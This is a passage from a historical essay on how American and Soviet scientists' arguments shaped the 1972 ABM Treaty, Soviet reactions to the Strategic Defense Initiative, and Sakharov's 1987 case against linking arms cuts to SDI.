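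Cost was another motive. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin told Johnson over lunch at Glassboro on 25 June that he had to hurry home to present a three-year budget. He said people kept asking him for more money for civilian construction and development, and when he could not grant every request, they left thinking he had not understood them. Kosygin may have said this to be agreeable, and he immediately added that he could not see military budgets falling while the United States spent more than $20 billion on Vietnam. But in London he had also complained about the price of ABM systems, even though he was arguing in their favour and had no reason to concede that they were expensive.

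An American system would have made the problem worse. After McNamara's announcement in September 1967, Soviet planners faced a competition with a richer country that had better computers, and Artsimovich's appeal for American machines that December suggests that Soviet scientists knew about the gap. A treaty would stop the American system from growing. This motive fits the timing well, because Moscow agreed to talks nine months after the announcement. It also requires very little theory, since a government can want to limit its rival's defences simply to avoid paying for more missiles to get past them. That reasoning is close to the American scientists' argument about the arms race, but Soviet officers could have worked it out as soon as they had an American system to worry about.

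Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms treaty with Washington because it would improve relations and give them a success to show at home. This helps to explain why they signed a treaty, but it doesn't explain as well why they accepted strict limits on missile defence. If they had still believed that an ABM system could protect Soviet cities, they could have looked for a success elsewhere.

### From the 1968 announcement to the Moscow summit

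On 1 July 1968, the day the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the two governments announced that they would negotiate on both offensive missiles and missile defence. Johnson had proposed the announcement in an exchange of messages with Kosygin. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not begin until late 1969.

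The participants disagree about what each side wanted at the start. In Timerbaev's account, the Americans mainly wanted to limit missile defence, while the Soviets wanted to limit offensive weapons, in which the United States had a huge lead. Yuriy Lebedev, a Soviet military expert at the talks, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that both delegations first tried to deal with offensive weapons, then realised that the main problem was ABM deployment. If Lebedev was right, some of the Soviet learning about missile defence happened among officials during the negotiations, years after Udaipur.

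Alongside the official negotiations, the White House had a direct link to the Soviet leaders, which President Nixon had requested from the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, in February 1969. Kissinger recalls in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that he and Dobrynin usually met alone in the White House Map Room and each kept his own notes. At first they talked in general terms, and once SALT had begun they explained their countries' strategic views to each other. Kissinger called this "thinking out loud", and it was meant to let Soviet leaders study American ideas before they had to respond to a proposal. From January 1971 the two men negotiated in detail. The Soviet leadership therefore had a regular, high-level source of American strategic thinking that was independent of Pugwash, although Kissinger himself had been in Moscow with the study group in 1967.

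In May 1971 the two governments agreed to aim for a permanent treaty on missile defence together with some restrictions on offensive weapons, and to leave a fuller agreement on offensive weapons for later. The Soviet side was now ready to accept lasting limits on defence in return for temporary and partial limits on offence, which was not quite the equal package Kosygin had demanded.

Kissinger thinks that wider politics then determined the pace. Soviet leaders had been delaying a summit to get concessions over Berlin. He secretly visited China in July 1971, and relations with Moscow moved forward rapidly after Nixon's government revealed the visit. Three weeks before the summit, Nixon resumed the bombing of North Vietnam and mined its harbours, but the Soviet leaders received him anyway. According to Kissinger, they needed a summit to balance the one Nixon had just held in Beijing, and the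 West German parliament had not yet ratified a treaty that they badly wanted. Kissinger designed this policy and likes to show that it worked. But at Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin had said that arms talks could be no more than academic while the Vietnam War continued. It is hard to explain in any other way why Brezhnev signed an arms treaty in May 1972 while American mines lay in the harbours of a Soviet ally.

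Kissinger's account explains the date of the summit and why the Soviets wanted to hold it, but not why the treaty limited missile defence so tightly. The American scientists had been arguing about what such an agreement should contain.

### American words and Soviet beliefs

By the time of SALT, Soviet officials were giving strategic reasons for limiting ABM systems, in public and in private talks with Americans. Evangelista takes this as a sign that somebody had taught Soviet leaders the argument. It shows that they knew the argument but not that they believed it, since Kosygin already knew part of it by February 1967 and did not agree with it. A negotiator who wants a treaty has good reason to explain his position in terms the other side already accepts. Kissinger admits that he and Dobrynin sometimes "presented arguments to serve the moment rather than disclose the ultimate goals".

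There is also reason to think that some of the belief was real. In the early 1960s Soviet strategy strongly emphasised striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. A general who plans to do that has no reason to value crisis stability. Over the decade the emphasis moved towards surviving an attack and retaliating, and a government that relies on retaliation has to worry about the other side's interceptors. By about 1970 the American argument therefore made more sense in Moscow than it had in 1964. The scientists probably did not cause this change in strategy. Much of the pressure for it came from the military, and the growth of the Soviet missile force was one of several possible causes.

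Records of Soviet leaders' private discussions would be better evidence, but little of this material has become public. The leaders' later behaviour is a poor substitute. They used the stability argument against an American shield after 1983, but it also served their interests by then, so their use of it does not show that they believed it.

Whether Soviet negotiators believed the argument against missile defence may not have mattered much at the time. Once both governments said that missile defence could be dangerous and that they would rely on deterrence, each could better predict what the other would do. Even a negotiator who repeated the argument without believing it helped to make an agreement possible. If the Soviets were not persuaded, the scientists would have given Moscow a vocabulary for the negotiations, which is a smaller achievement than the conversion Kubbig describes.

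### What the treaty allowed

The treaty banned any ABM system designed to defend a whole country. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM launchers, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Neither could give its air-defence missiles the ability to intercept strategic missiles, which addressed American suspicion of the Tallinn network. Each side would use satellites and other means of its own to check the other's compliance, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

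In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one missile-defence site each, either at the capital or at a missile field. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but soon gave it up as not worth running.

These limits were useful to a country worried about a first strike. In the earlier example, a shield of 300 interceptors reduced a weakened retaliation of 100 warheads to about 9. A shield of 100 interceptors, again firing two at each warhead, could engage only 50, and about 55 of the 100 would arrive. In practice more would arrive, because a single site can protect only the area around it.

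The limits required little change from the Soviet Union. Moscow's system had about 64 interceptors ready by 1970 and could grow by half and still comply, though the rest of the country had to go without missile defence. Under the 1974 change, the Soviet Union kept one site, around a big city, which was the kind of defence Gell-Mann had considered destabilising.

Moscow gave up the freedom to build a nationwide missile defence later. Whether that was a real sacrifice again depends on how hopeful its leaders were about the technology.

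### Missiles after 1972

Along with the treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of strategic missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already begun to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads. McNamara had cited the prospect of a full Soviet ABM system as a reason for them. The treaty ruled out such a system, but the Pentagon kept the warheads and added more. The Soviet Union fitted its own missiles with multiple warheads a few years later. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew rapidly throughout the decade, while the American stockpile rose for a time and then declined slightly.

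Critics of the treaty can say that it failed by the scientists' own standard, because the scientists had argued that interceptors drive the growth of offensive arsenals, yet the arsenals grew without them. The Soviet build-up was already so fast that it is hard to imagine a race in missile defence making it much faster. The treaty also seems unlikely to have prevented much construction of defences just after 1972, because the United States had no plan for a defence against a full Soviet attack and the Soviet Union was struggling to finish the defence of one city.

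Part of this criticism goes too far. The argument was that missile defence gives the other side one reason to build more warheads, not the only one. Governments also built them to match the rival's numbers, to aim at more targets, and because they had already paid for the factories. Defences on both sides would have added another reason. But nobody can observe the arms race that would have happened without the treaty, so we can say only that any restraint was too small to show in the warhead totals.

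Another criticism is that American leaders never accepted the theory either. Kissinger defended the limits to Congress in 1972, three years after advising Nixon that a ban was probably against American interests. If American officials could sign the treaty with such mixed feelings, Soviet leaders need not have fully believed the theory to sign it.

The political benefits are easier to see. The treaty and the Interim Agreement were the first agreements to limit the two countries' strategic weapons. They made later negotiations easier, and relations improved for several years. The next round of talks led to SALT II in 1979, which did limit missiles with multiple warheads. President Carter withdrew it from consideration after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the American Senate never ratified it. By 1983 most of the cooperation of the 1970s had collapsed, but the ABM Treaty remained in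 force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### How strong is each link?

| Claim | Strength of the evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Americans persuaded Soviet scientists | Strong for Millionshchikov, moderate for the others | The witnesses were Western participants speaking about thirty years later |
| Their arguments reached the Soviet government | Fairly strong for the Foreign Ministry, moderate for Brezhnev and Kosygin | Timerbaev's file also contained approaches from American officials |
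| The leaders accepted the argument | Weak to moderate for the arms race, weak for crises | Kosygin could explain it in 1967 while rejecting it |
| Accepting it changed Soviet policy | Weak | The limits cost Moscow little, and it had other reasons to want a treaty |

The scientists could have influenced the treaty even if some of these links were weak. Even if Brezhnev never thought about crisis stability, a respected academician who told him that limits were sensible, and that honest Americans thought so too, would have made it easier to overrule people like Shchukin. Such help matters most when leaders are already inclined to agree, as they seem to have been by 1968. The two governments would probably have negotiated over strategic weapons without Pugwash or the study group, but the Soviet Union might not have explored limits on missile defence as early as March 1966, or accepted such low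 ones in 1972. If the scientists made a difference, it was most likely to the timing of that first step or to how low the final limits were.

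## Soviet fears of the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1986

On 23 March 1983, almost eleven years after the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Union of Concerned Scientists quoted these words at the start of a critical report, which The New York Review of Books excerpted. Reagan did not specify a design, and his administration did not formally set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) until January 1984.

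Much of the early research was on lasers and particle beams, some of which would be based on satellites. They would attack missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are burning. A missile is then large, hot and easy to see, and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. A defence that worked then would not have to tell warheads from decoys, the problem that had troubled American designers since Nike-Zeus. But Soviet launch sites were far inland, so much of the defence would have to be in space.

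### What Soviet leaders feared

Soviet leaders responded within days. According to Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, they accused the United States of trying to prevent Soviet forces from retaliating effectively after an American first strike. American scientists had made the same argument about weakened retaliation to Soviet colleagues in the 1960s, and American intelligence analysts still applied it to Soviet defences in their estimate for 1983.

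Other American weapons made the accusation more plausible. The United States was modernising its missiles, which would make them better at destroying Soviet forces on the ground. It was also about to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe, including the Pershing II, which could in theory hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Soviet planners wanted the new Moscow ABM system to be able to intercept up to 35 Pershings. Someone in Moscow could see these missiles and a missile shield as the two parts of a first-strike capability, whatever the Americans intended.

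Soviet officials also feared that weapons in orbit could attack the ground. They avoided the name SDI and spoke of "space-strike weapons". In June 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that March, wrote to Reagan that Washington talked about defence but was developing a new offensive weapon. He asked what difference it made whether missiles or lasers carried out a first strike. Aleksandr Shchukin had similarly wondered in December 1967 whether interceptors could serve as offensive weapons. Ways of getting warheads past a shield would not have eased this fear, because they would not protect a command post from a beam that arrived without warning.

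In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, gave some support to Soviet fears that the lasers could be used to attack. They calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set a city on fire within minutes. In March 1986 three physicists from the US National Academy of Sciences' arms-control committee told the State Department they thought the danger was much smaller. In their view, lasers were inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos, though they might damage aircraft or blind people over a wide area. Nuclear weapons were far more effective, so the United States had little reason to use lasers this way. This was a good argument that Washington was unlikely to do so, but Gorbachev had told Reagan that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions.

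A technological surprise was harder to rule out. Soviet engineers had spent much of the 1970s on Terra-3, a programme to develop high-power lasers for missile defence. The government ended it in 1978 because the lasers could not destroy warheads. This failure was a reason to doubt SDI, but the United States had more money and better computers, and might succeed.

Trying to match the Americans could be ruinous, and the Soviet leadership already worried about what military spending was doing to the economy. Podvig adds that the leaders also worried about their own defence industry, which wanted a programme as large as the American one and which they were not confident they could control.

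The Soviets also felt betrayed. They had signed a treaty based on an American argument that an American president was now rejecting. Von Hippel recalls that in 1983 a group of Soviet academicians wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether professional opinion about the feasibility of missile defence had changed. The question was polite, but it reminded the Americans of what they had been telling Soviet colleagues since 1964.

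### The space shield that Moscow turned down

Soviet scientists had already argued among themselves about space-based defence. Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, describes two such disputes in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. In one, Gersh Budker, who designed particle accelerators, proposed in 1969 to put weapons in space that would fire beams of neutral particles. Lev Artsimovich, who had discussed missile defence with Americans at Pugwash, helped defeat the idea within the Academy.

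Around 1980 the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomei went directly to Leonid Brezhnev with a plan for interceptor missiles in orbit. Vitali Shabanov, a deputy defence minister, chaired a review in which Velikhov took part. The reviewers rejected the plan as too expensive and too vulnerable, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). Velikhov later noted that the plan closely resembled the first-phase system that the Reagan administration proposed in its last year.

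Velikhov said these debates had "vaccinated" Soviet scientists against such ideas, but not everyone in the government was persuaded. He said the government stopped its work on beam weapons around the time of the ABM Treaty, but Podvig's evidence shows that Terra-3 continued until 1978. In 1976 the government also began work on two space-based weapons, a laser called Skif and an interceptor called Kaskad. Both were meant to attack satellites rather than missiles, but their technology overlapped with that of missile defence. Velikhov's article first appeared in a Foreign Ministry journal, where he had good reason to make the scientists' victories look complete.

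When Reagan gave his speech on missile defence, some well-placed Soviet scientists had recently studied a similar system and knew why their own government had rejected it.

### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Less than a month after the speech, the Soviet Academy discussed it. Velikhov recalled that the discussion was difficult because the government had not yet taken a position and secrecy prevented members from using all their arguments. That spring he founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat.

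Velikhov had succeeded Artsimovich as head of the Soviet fusion programme and had succeeded Mikhail Millionshchikov as the Academy's vice-president for applied physics and mathematics. Roald Sagdeev, one of his deputies on the committee, was also a plasma physicist and directed the Space Research Institute. Andrei Kokoshin studied military and political affairs at the Academy's institute on the United States and Canada.

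Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, including himself, about arms control. He also wanted to reopen the old discussion of missile defence with the roles reversed. Soviet scientists would now try, through American scientists, to convince the American government that missile defence was counterproductive.

Velikhov also advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military-Industrial Commission set up an internal review of beam weapons, which Velikhov also chaired. Its members came from the armed forces and the defence industry, and they concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig considers it almost certain that their conclusions were much the same as those in the committee's public reports. If so, the scientists were telling their own government much the same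 thing as they told foreigners. But Velikhov led both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments would have been.

The Committee of Soviet Scientists circulated a first draft of its study in 1983, warning that a space-based system could be used for a first strike as well as for defence. A version published the next year had a chapter on attacks from space against targets on the ground. *Weaponry in space*, the book version published in Russian and English in 1986, argued that SDI was not purely defensive, and that deploying it would start a new round of the arms race and make nuclear war more likely.

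The study relied on descriptions of SDI in American publications such as *Aviation Week and Space Technology*, and on rough calculations that other physicists could check. Openly publishing a technical discussion of future weapons was unprecedented in the Soviet Union. Some citizens wrote angry letters demanding that the government prosecute the scientists for revealing how it would defeat SDI, but the government ignored the letters.

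### Cheap ways past a space-based shield

The committee's main conclusion was that countermeasures would cost much less than a space-based defence. This exchange-ratio argument dates from the 1960s, but it is stronger for satellites because those in low orbits keep moving, so most are out of range of the launch sites at any given moment. If one in ten is in range, the defender has to put ten more lasers into orbit to have one more in position, while the attacker can add missiles at a single site.

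Podvig lists the main countermeasures that Soviet engineers studied, which experts were also discussing openly at the time:

- **Faster engines** would shorten the boost phase and leave the lasers less time.
- **Spinning the missile** would spread the heat. If a beam covers the missile's full width, spinning cuts the average heating at any point on its side to about a third (1/π) of what the most exposed point would otherwise receive.
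- **Heat-absorbing coatings** would protect the missile's body.
- **Decoys and harder-to-detect warheads** would confuse any defences that came into play after the boost phase.
- **Attacks on the satellites** would blind or destroy part of the defence.

Soviet engineers also studied a "modular" version of the large SS-18 missile with eight second stages. One missile would become eight targets early in its powered flight, before a boost-phase defence had finished attacking it.

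Soviet scientists also made the argument to the American public. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'* reported Velikhov's claim that the responses then in development would be twice as cost-effective as SDI. Sagdeev said deploying SDI would lead to a Soviet build-up of long-range weapons. These technical judgements were also warnings, and both men had reason to make the Soviet response sound cheap and certain.

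American supporters of SDI disagreed. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* argued that countermeasures would be costly or risky, and that the Kremlin could not be confident of destroying any particular target. This uncertainty might well have deterred a Soviet first strike on American missiles. It matters less for retaliation, because a government can threaten terrible damage without knowing which cities its warheads will reach.

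Podvig's documents mostly support the Soviet scientists on cost. By 1987 the Soviet government had an anti-satellite programme, Kontseptsiya-R, which officials expected to cost about 5 per cent as much as the Soviet ground-based defence programme and less than 1 per cent as much as the space programme approved in response to SDI. The second comparison makes the countermeasures look cheaper than they were, because the space programme also included heavy rockets, a space station and ordinary satellites. Kontseptsiya-R also left out the changes to missiles. The next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s, but that was soon enough if Velikhov's reviewers were right about the year 2000.

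### Talking to the Americans

Only the Federation of American Scientists replied directly to the academicians' open letter. Veterans of the American atomic bomb project had founded the federation to work for nuclear disarmament. It had joined a partial boycott of scientific contacts, mainly because of the Soviet government's treatment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but it accepted Velikhov's invitation to visit. In November 1983 its chairman, von Hippel, and three colleagues flew to Moscow and then to Tbilisi for talks with the committee.

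The committee talked with Americans who already agreed with it and, to the surprise of some of them, also opened discussions with Edward Teller, a leading supporter of SDI. But it found agreement easier with SDI's critics. In 1984 the *space weapons* supplement of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed an analysis by the American critics Richard Garwin and John Pike, followed by an article in which Velikhov agreed with their main points.

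The two countries' academies of sciences had begun a quieter exchange before SDI. Five secretaries of the Central Committee voted in December 1980 to approve a visit by the Americans, according to a document in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). The two groups began meeting in June 1981, and Velikhov took over the Soviet side the following year. The Soviet scientists needed the party's permission to take part, so senior officials knew about the talks and could ask what the Americans had said.

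In early 1983, before Reagan's speech, Velikhov and Garwin discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons at one of these meetings. Soviet scientists later suggested a moratorium to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff. In August the Soviet Union stopped testing such weapons and proposed a treaty at the United Nations. Von Hippel says the draft owed a good deal to one by Garwin and the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Podvig agrees that scientists' efforts contributed, but also sees the moves as continuing earlier Soviet diplomacy rather than responding directly to SDI. The American proposal seems to have influenced Soviet policy within months, much faster than arguments against missile defence had in the 1960s.

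The committee had little effect on the American debate over SDI. Von Hippel, who was friendly with its leaders and worked closely with them, called its direct impact "negligible". Americans who opposed SDI could already turn to Garwin and Hans Bethe, and those who supported it were unlikely to take advice from a group led by a Soviet official.

### American fears about the treaty and Soviet defences

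Many American scientists feared that SDI would destroy the ABM Treaty. The treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based defences did not cover research, and the two sides had not agreed exactly where research ended and development began. In October 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based systems using new technologies such as lasers, though it said it would keep to the stricter reading for the time being.

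This concern came up in the private talks. Minutes by the National Academy of Sciences (1986) record a meeting of the two academies' delegations in Washington that April. The agenda included the boundary between permitted and forbidden work on missile defence and in outer space. The Americans included Paul Doty and Spurgeon Keeny, who had both dealt with the Soviet ABM system in the 1960s. Sagdeev, who led the Soviet delegation, began by saying he was worried that relations between the two countries were deteriorating.

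American officials were more worried about Soviet defences. The Heritage Foundation made this case publicly in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, arguing that Moscow might suddenly abandon the treaty and build a nationwide defence, and that the Soviets opposed SDI only because they feared losing the race. The Pentagon published an artist's picture of a powerful laser at Sary Shagan, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1985 the Pentagon and the State Department jointly said that the lasers there might already be able to attack satellites.

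In July 1989 Velikhov took a group of Americans to see the site at Sary Shagan. Von Hippel's report, printed with Velikhov's article, describes a set of ruby lasers with a combined average output of about 100 watts and a carbon dioxide laser of 20 kilowatts. An American laser at White Sands was about a hundred times as powerful as the carbon dioxide laser. The visitors had only three hours and no laser specialist, and CIA analysts later told them that there might be a second laser facility at Sary Shagan. Podvig also found that the Soviet Union had tested a laser of about one megawatt on an aircraft. The Pentagon had greatly exaggerated what was in the building the Americans visited, but it was right that the Soviet Union had a serious laser programme.

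American officials had a better case about the radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a radar that looks across a country's own territory could guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986*, Velikhov repeated the official explanation that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and said this use ruled out even early warning.

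Von Hippel and colleagues, who admired Velikhov, describe the radar as an early-warning radar in a place the treaty did not allow. Velikhov helped arrange for Americans to visit it in 1987, and about three years later the Soviet government began to tear it down. He may have believed the official explanation in 1986, but he advised the leadership on advanced weapons and was in a better position than most to doubt it. An American who heard him defend the radar had some reason to wonder whether he was also following instructions when he talked about SDI.

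| Fear | Where scientists raised it with each other | Where officials or others raised it |
|---|---|---|
| A shield against a weakened Soviet retaliation | The Soviet committee's studies | Soviet statements from March 1983 |
| Attacks from space on the ground | The committee's 1983 draft, a copy of which reached Hans Bethe | Gorbachev's 1985 letter to Reagan |
| An American technological surprise | Indirectly, in the 1983 open letter | Internal Soviet reviews |
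| A ruinous arms race | The committee's book, as a warning about a new round | Discussions within the Soviet leadership |
| Betrayal of the case against missile defence | Indirectly, in the 1983 open letter | Western analysts' explanations of Soviet behaviour |
| The loss of the ABM Treaty | The academies' agenda in April 1986 | The American public debate |
| Soviet lasers and the Krasnoyarsk radar | Site visits in 1987 and 1989 | Pentagon reports and the press |

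The scientists seem to have begun discussing American officials' fears late in their exchanges, perhaps because most of the American participants opposed SDI and did not want to help the case for it.

### Public alarm and private assessments

Some critics thought the Soviet campaign against SDI was propaganda. Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs* pointed out that designers of Soviet space weapons had signed an open letter to the world's scientists in support of Moscow's proposals for peace in space. One signatory, Chelomei, had wanted to put Soviet interceptors into orbit a few years earlier. His signature is poor evidence of a principled objection to space weapons, though someone who had designed such a system could still fear an American one.

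Podvig's study is the best available check on Soviet officials' public statements. It draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry. The papers include official documents and notes from the time, though one adviser's files show more about weapons programmes than about what Gorbachev feared.

The papers show that Soviet alarm came before any serious analysis. The Military-Industrial Commission held about twenty meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not connect the subject of any of them to SDI. Soviet military and industrial planners did not specifically consider SDI's effects in their estimates until about 1985. In 1983 Soviet leaders were reacting mainly to what Reagan seemed to want, because nobody yet knew what the United States would build. Their reaction may have been partly propaganda, but Reagan's apparent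 intention could also have frightened them before they had examined any plans.

In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large programmes, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for weapons in space. Together they were meant to give the Soviet Union the technology for a multi-layered missile defence by 1995, in case it decided to build one. SK-1000 included research on weapons that could strike the ground from space, which Soviet diplomats were accusing the Americans of developing. Although neither programme was a public gesture, they are not clear evidence of fear, because many of the projects were older than SDI and the defence industry used the American programme to get more reliable funding for them. Podvig found that the leaders' worries about stability played essentially no part in the industry's decisions.

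These decisions also cast doubt on von Hippel's claim, in *Contributions Of Arms-Control Physicists To The End Of The Cold War* (1996), that the Committee of Soviet Scientists persuaded Gorbachev in 1986 not to try to launch a Soviet "Star Wars" programme. His government had approved something close to one the year before. In May 1987 the Soviet Union tried to put an 80-ton mock-up of the Skif laser weapon into orbit, but failed because of a software error. By then officials had cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The committee may have helped to persuade Gorbachev not to continue with such programmes, but he had already agreed to start them. When asked about influence in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), Velikhov himself said that officials had the most and called Akhromeyev the driving force.

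Gorbachev's private remarks to his advisers in March 1986 are better evidence that the fear was real, because he had no foreign audience to impress. He asked whether they should perhaps be less afraid of SDI, and said that they could not ignore it but should get over their obsession with it.

It is not certain what Gorbachev feared about SDI. Soviet specialists did not expect American beam weapons to work soon, and Podvig thinks the leaders were more concerned that SDI would block the arms cuts they wanted and strengthen the demands of their own defence industry. That would explain why they kept objecting to a system that their scientists expected to defeat cheaply. It explains less well why Gorbachev complained about lasers that could attack without warning, a complaint he repeated at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986.

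At Reykjavik Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures. The government approved the resulting plans in 1987. They mostly used proven technology, and they gave Soviet leaders more confidence that they could reduce their missile forces even if the Americans continued with SDI.

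## How Soviet scientists argued that SDI need not block arms cuts

At Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that they wanted a world without nuclear weapons but could not agree on the first cuts, because the Soviet Union would cut offensive missiles only if SDI was limited. The physicist Andrei Sakharov argued against this condition, known as linkage, at a forum in Moscow in February 1987. Two weeks later, on 28 February, Gorbachev dropped it for intermediate-range missiles. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, von Hippel (2017), one of the forum's organisers, says he believes Sakharov helped to bring about the change.

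### What linkage prevented at Reykjavik

Soviet officials had linked missile cuts to limits on defence before Gorbachev became leader. In 1984, when the two governments were discussing a return to arms talks, the Soviet side wanted to negotiate a ban on space weapons before discussing offensive missiles. It later agreed to discuss both at once, but still insisted on limits to defence before any cuts. At a General Staff meeting that October, someone suggested that if the negotiators finished a missile agreement first, the two sides should not carry it out until they had settled the issue of space weapons. Podvig found no sign that Soviet officials wanted to trade missiles for limits on SDI. They thought deep cuts were impossible while the other side was free to build a defence, and they were prepared to wait.

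This was Kosygin's position of 1967 turned round, since Gorbachev now refused to cut offence unless the Americans limited defence.

The earlier example of two countries with 1,000 warheads each shows why this made sense. Suppose both halve their arsenals, but one keeps its 300 interceptors. If a first strike still destroys nine warheads in ten, the other country has 50 left to retaliate with instead of 100. The country with the interceptors could then fire six at each warhead and would probably stop every one. Its defence would be much better than before the cuts, even though it had bought nothing new.

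Gorbachev had asked for the Reykjavik meeting less than four weeks earlier, in a letter to Reagan that the National Security Archive has published. He arrived with large concessions, ready to halve strategic weapons, to leave British and French nuclear weapons out of the count, and to accept the "zero option", Reagan's 1981 proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, the Soviet Defence Ministry accepted the zero option only as part of a package that also covered strategic weapons and space. In return for these concessions, Gorbachev wanted Reagan to keep SDI within the limits of the ABM Treaty for ten years. Reagan refused. The Americans would gladly have signed a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, but Gorbachev would not.

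Two days after the summit he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union had offered so much that it needed complete guarantees of its security in return. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, he warned the Foreign Ministry against trying any tricks and said the position was "only the package".

### The case for cutting anyway

Linkage rested on the assumption that an American shield might work well enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate. Evgeny Velikhov's committee of scientists had argued since 1983 that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based shield for much less than the shield would cost to build. If so, Moscow could cut its missiles immediately and keep the countermeasures in reserve. It would need them only if the United States deployed a defence. Deployment would take many years, and Moscow could watch it happen. Insisting on linkage left every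 American missile in place, including those that most threatened Soviet forces on the ground.

Decoys show how this changes the example. With nine perfect decoys for each warhead, the shield stops only about 14 warheads, so after both sides halve their arsenals, about 36 of the remaining 50 still arrive. The cuts reduce the retaliation, but the shield no longer comes close to eliminating it. (Decoys would not help against boost-phase lasers, which called for the other countermeasures.)

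The argument gets weaker as the arsenals shrink. If each country had only 50 warheads, five would survive a first strike, and the 300 interceptors could fire six times at each surviving warhead and decoy. Countermeasures could therefore justify halving the arsenals, but not the complete nuclear disarmament that both leaders said they wanted. The Soviet Union would still have needed limits on defence for that.

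Sakharov opposed linkage because he thought SDI would never have any military significance. In the 1968 essay that lost him his job in the nuclear weapons programme, he had written of "the practical impossibility of preventing a massive rocket attack" and cited an article by the American physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe. The best-known Soviet argument for ignoring SDI therefore drew on the case Americans had made against missile defence in the 1960s.

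Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, expected Reagan's successors to abandon SDI because they could not afford it. He also thought the United States would not break the ABM Treaty while nuclear reductions were making progress.

Supporters of linkage could reply that this was a gamble. Cuts were one of the few things Washington wanted from Moscow, and if Soviet leaders gave them away they would have little left to bargain with. The physicists might be wrong about a technology that nobody had built, and missiles take years to replace. Soviet defence officials did consider the worst case. A memorandum of 27 January 1987, which Podvig found in Vitalii Kataev's papers, analysed four scenarios, including one in which both countries halved their forces and the United States then withdrew from all the treaties.

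### The forum of February 1987

Sakharov was a co-inventor of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the country's most famous dissident. The government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky in 1980, after he denounced the invasion of Afghanistan, and Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986. Von Hippel suspects the timing was deliberate, because Sakharov's exile would have embarrassed the organisers of an international forum planned for February.

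Stone and von Hippel arrived in Moscow a few days early and visited Sakharov and his wife, Elena Bonner, at their apartment on 11 February. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and proceed with arms reductions. Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines.

The KGB was also recording the conversation, and its chief sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. The Russian government released the transcript in 1992, and Matthew Evangelista gave von Hippel a copy. Somebody had underlined parts of it. The underlined passages von Hippel describes either compare the two countries' warheads and missiles or concern an invitation for Sakharov to visit the United States. He mentions none about SDI or linkage. If Gorbachev did the underlining, he may have been more interested in what the Americans knew about nuclear weapons than in their advice to Sakharov.

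The forum, "For a Nuclear-Free World, for the Survival of Humanity", met from 14 to 16 February. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets invite dissident* named Velikhov as the forum's chief sponsor and said invitations had gone to religious, cultural and business figures as well as scientists. More than 900 people from 80 countries came, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Velikhov and von Hippel organised the scientists' part.

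In *Of Arms and Reforms*, a statement published that spring, Sakharov said that he spoke at three sessions. He doubted that SDI would work but opposed making an arms agreement depend on the United States abandoning it. This contradicted his government's declared policy, and he said it in Moscow, in front of foreigners, two months after his exile ended. In 1973 a KGB man had made Vasily Emelyanov withdraw his name from a Pugwash statement for a much smaller offence.

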